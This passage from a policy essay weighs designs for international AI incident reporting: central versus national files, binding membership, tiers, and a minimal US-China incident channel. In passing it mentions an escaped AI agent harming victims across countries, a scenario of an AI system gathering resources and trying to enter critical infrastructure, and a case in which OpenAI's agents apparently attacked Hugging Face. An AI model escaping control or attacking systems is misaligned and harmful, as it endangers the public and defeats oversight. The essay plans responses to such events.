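With a central store, analysts can look for patterns across all reports, corrections have to be made in only one place, and a small country needs little equipment. But anyone who breaks in could get every report, and auditors found thousands of serious security flaws in SIS. Keeping files nationally leaves each originator in control of its own reports, but linking the files in pairs, as in Prüm, would take many more connections than linking them through a central hub.

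CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends that the United States adopt a federated system with common standards. The Future Society reports support for shared databases and for connecting national systems without making them identical.

It seems best to centralise only the warnings and the index, which everyone may see. Full reports would stay in national files and be sent through a hub that doesn't store them. This would make some patterns harder to find, because analysts would have to request each report. A trusted intermediary could remove company names and publish summaries, as the Future Society suggests, but there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which company was involved.

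#### Voluntary or binding?

Experts at the Future Society's meeting saw problems with both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Companies that have to report may send poor reports just to comply, while voluntary systems tend to miss the serious harms that companies most want to hide. The same probably applies to governments.

One compromise is to let countries choose whether to join but bind those that do. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests a similar arrangement for a body in which AI companies would share security information, with reporting requirements tied to the benefits of membership. The European Union's *Prüm II Regulation* (2024) uses the same approach for its index of police records, which states can search only if they open their own records to searches.

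However, shutting out a country that stopped sending reports would make its hospitals less safe, and might make its neighbours' networks less safe too. A member that breaks the rules should therefore lose the right to search the index but still receive urgent warnings.

#### A small trusted group or wide membership?

A small group of countries can share more sensitive information and agree on rules faster, but an escaped AI agent could have victims in any country. At the UN meeting in July, the co-chair from Costa Rica cited an assessment that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, had no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance. She proposed "minimal viable interoperability", which would include shared terms and compatible incident reports before the UN's next dialogue in 2027.

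She also said that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13. A group without either country would include the makers of only about 12% of these models, and adding the United States would raise this to 67%. These figures are for models, not incidents, but they suggest that a group of like-minded countries without the United States would mostly exchange reports by victims.

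Membership could have levels. Any country with a working contact office would receive warnings, countries that had passed the full entry test could search the index, and a few close allies would exchange evaluation findings. But countries on the outer level might stay there for years, as Britain has with SIS, and have little reason to send their own reports.

#### A minimal channel for the United States and China

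Neither country is likely to let the other search its reports, but each still needs a way to tell the other that an attack was an accident. In 2024, Lawfare, a website on law and national security, published a proposal for an AI hotline. In one of the proposal's scenarios, Chinese officials learn that an AI system from a third country is gathering resources on stock markets and trying to enter critical infrastructure, and the two governments have only minutes to respond together.

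In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh explain why existing hotlines are inadequate. Calls on the defence line require 48 hours' notice, and nobody answered the calls made after the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and the 2001 collision between two military aircraft. They want a voluntary channel for technical facts, which civilian agencies would also use outside emergencies. The State Department could run the American side with CAISI, the US government's model-testing centre, and China's foreign ministry could work with the country's internet regulator.

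In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren prefer a standing dialogue modelled on a military agreement about safety at sea. Participants would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and review incidents afterwards. The dialogue would include both military and civilian groups. Military contacts are often the first to stop when relations worsen, but soldiers also need to know quickly that an apparent attack was a mistake. A civilian desk that stayed open and copied its messages to both militaries might be a reasonable compromise.

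The proposals differ on what should count as an incident. Elmgren and Koh would cover only events that endanger life or property and need an urgent large-scale response. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short undated paper, sets much lower thresholds: death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or an hour's disruption of critical infrastructure. By comparison, California's threshold for property damage is $1 billion.

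The lower limit would probably produce too many reports for a channel between rivals, and would still miss a breakout that caused no measurable loss. The paper also gives governments a deadline of 48 hours from the incident itself. In the Hugging Face case, that deadline would have passed before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

The channel should accept questions about any serious attack, even if the other side refuses to discuss some of them. Elmgren and Koh would exclude clearly hostile acts by a state, which is a sensible way to keep the channel technical. But a government under attack may not know whether the attack is deliberate, and it needs to be able to call while it is still unsure.

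Each government might also suspect the other of learning more than it reveals. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 companies and found that 60% of the American firms and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on new risks. China can therefore already read a good deal about American failures. The Chinese government may know more about its own companies than the public does, because several rules require them to report misuse or illegal content to the authorities, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025).

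The two governments have since announced a dialogue and an incident channel. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to agree on how to define urgent safety concerns. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns of ending up with "a channel rather than a process", which could happen if no capable agency did the work behind the channel.

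The police record suggests starting with very little. A message could contain an event number, the attack's technical traces, whether the attack was still going on, and a statement that nobody had ordered it. The recipient couldn't verify that statement, but it could compare the traces with its own logs. The two offices should also exchange a test message every week, so that each would notice before an emergency if the other had stopped answering.
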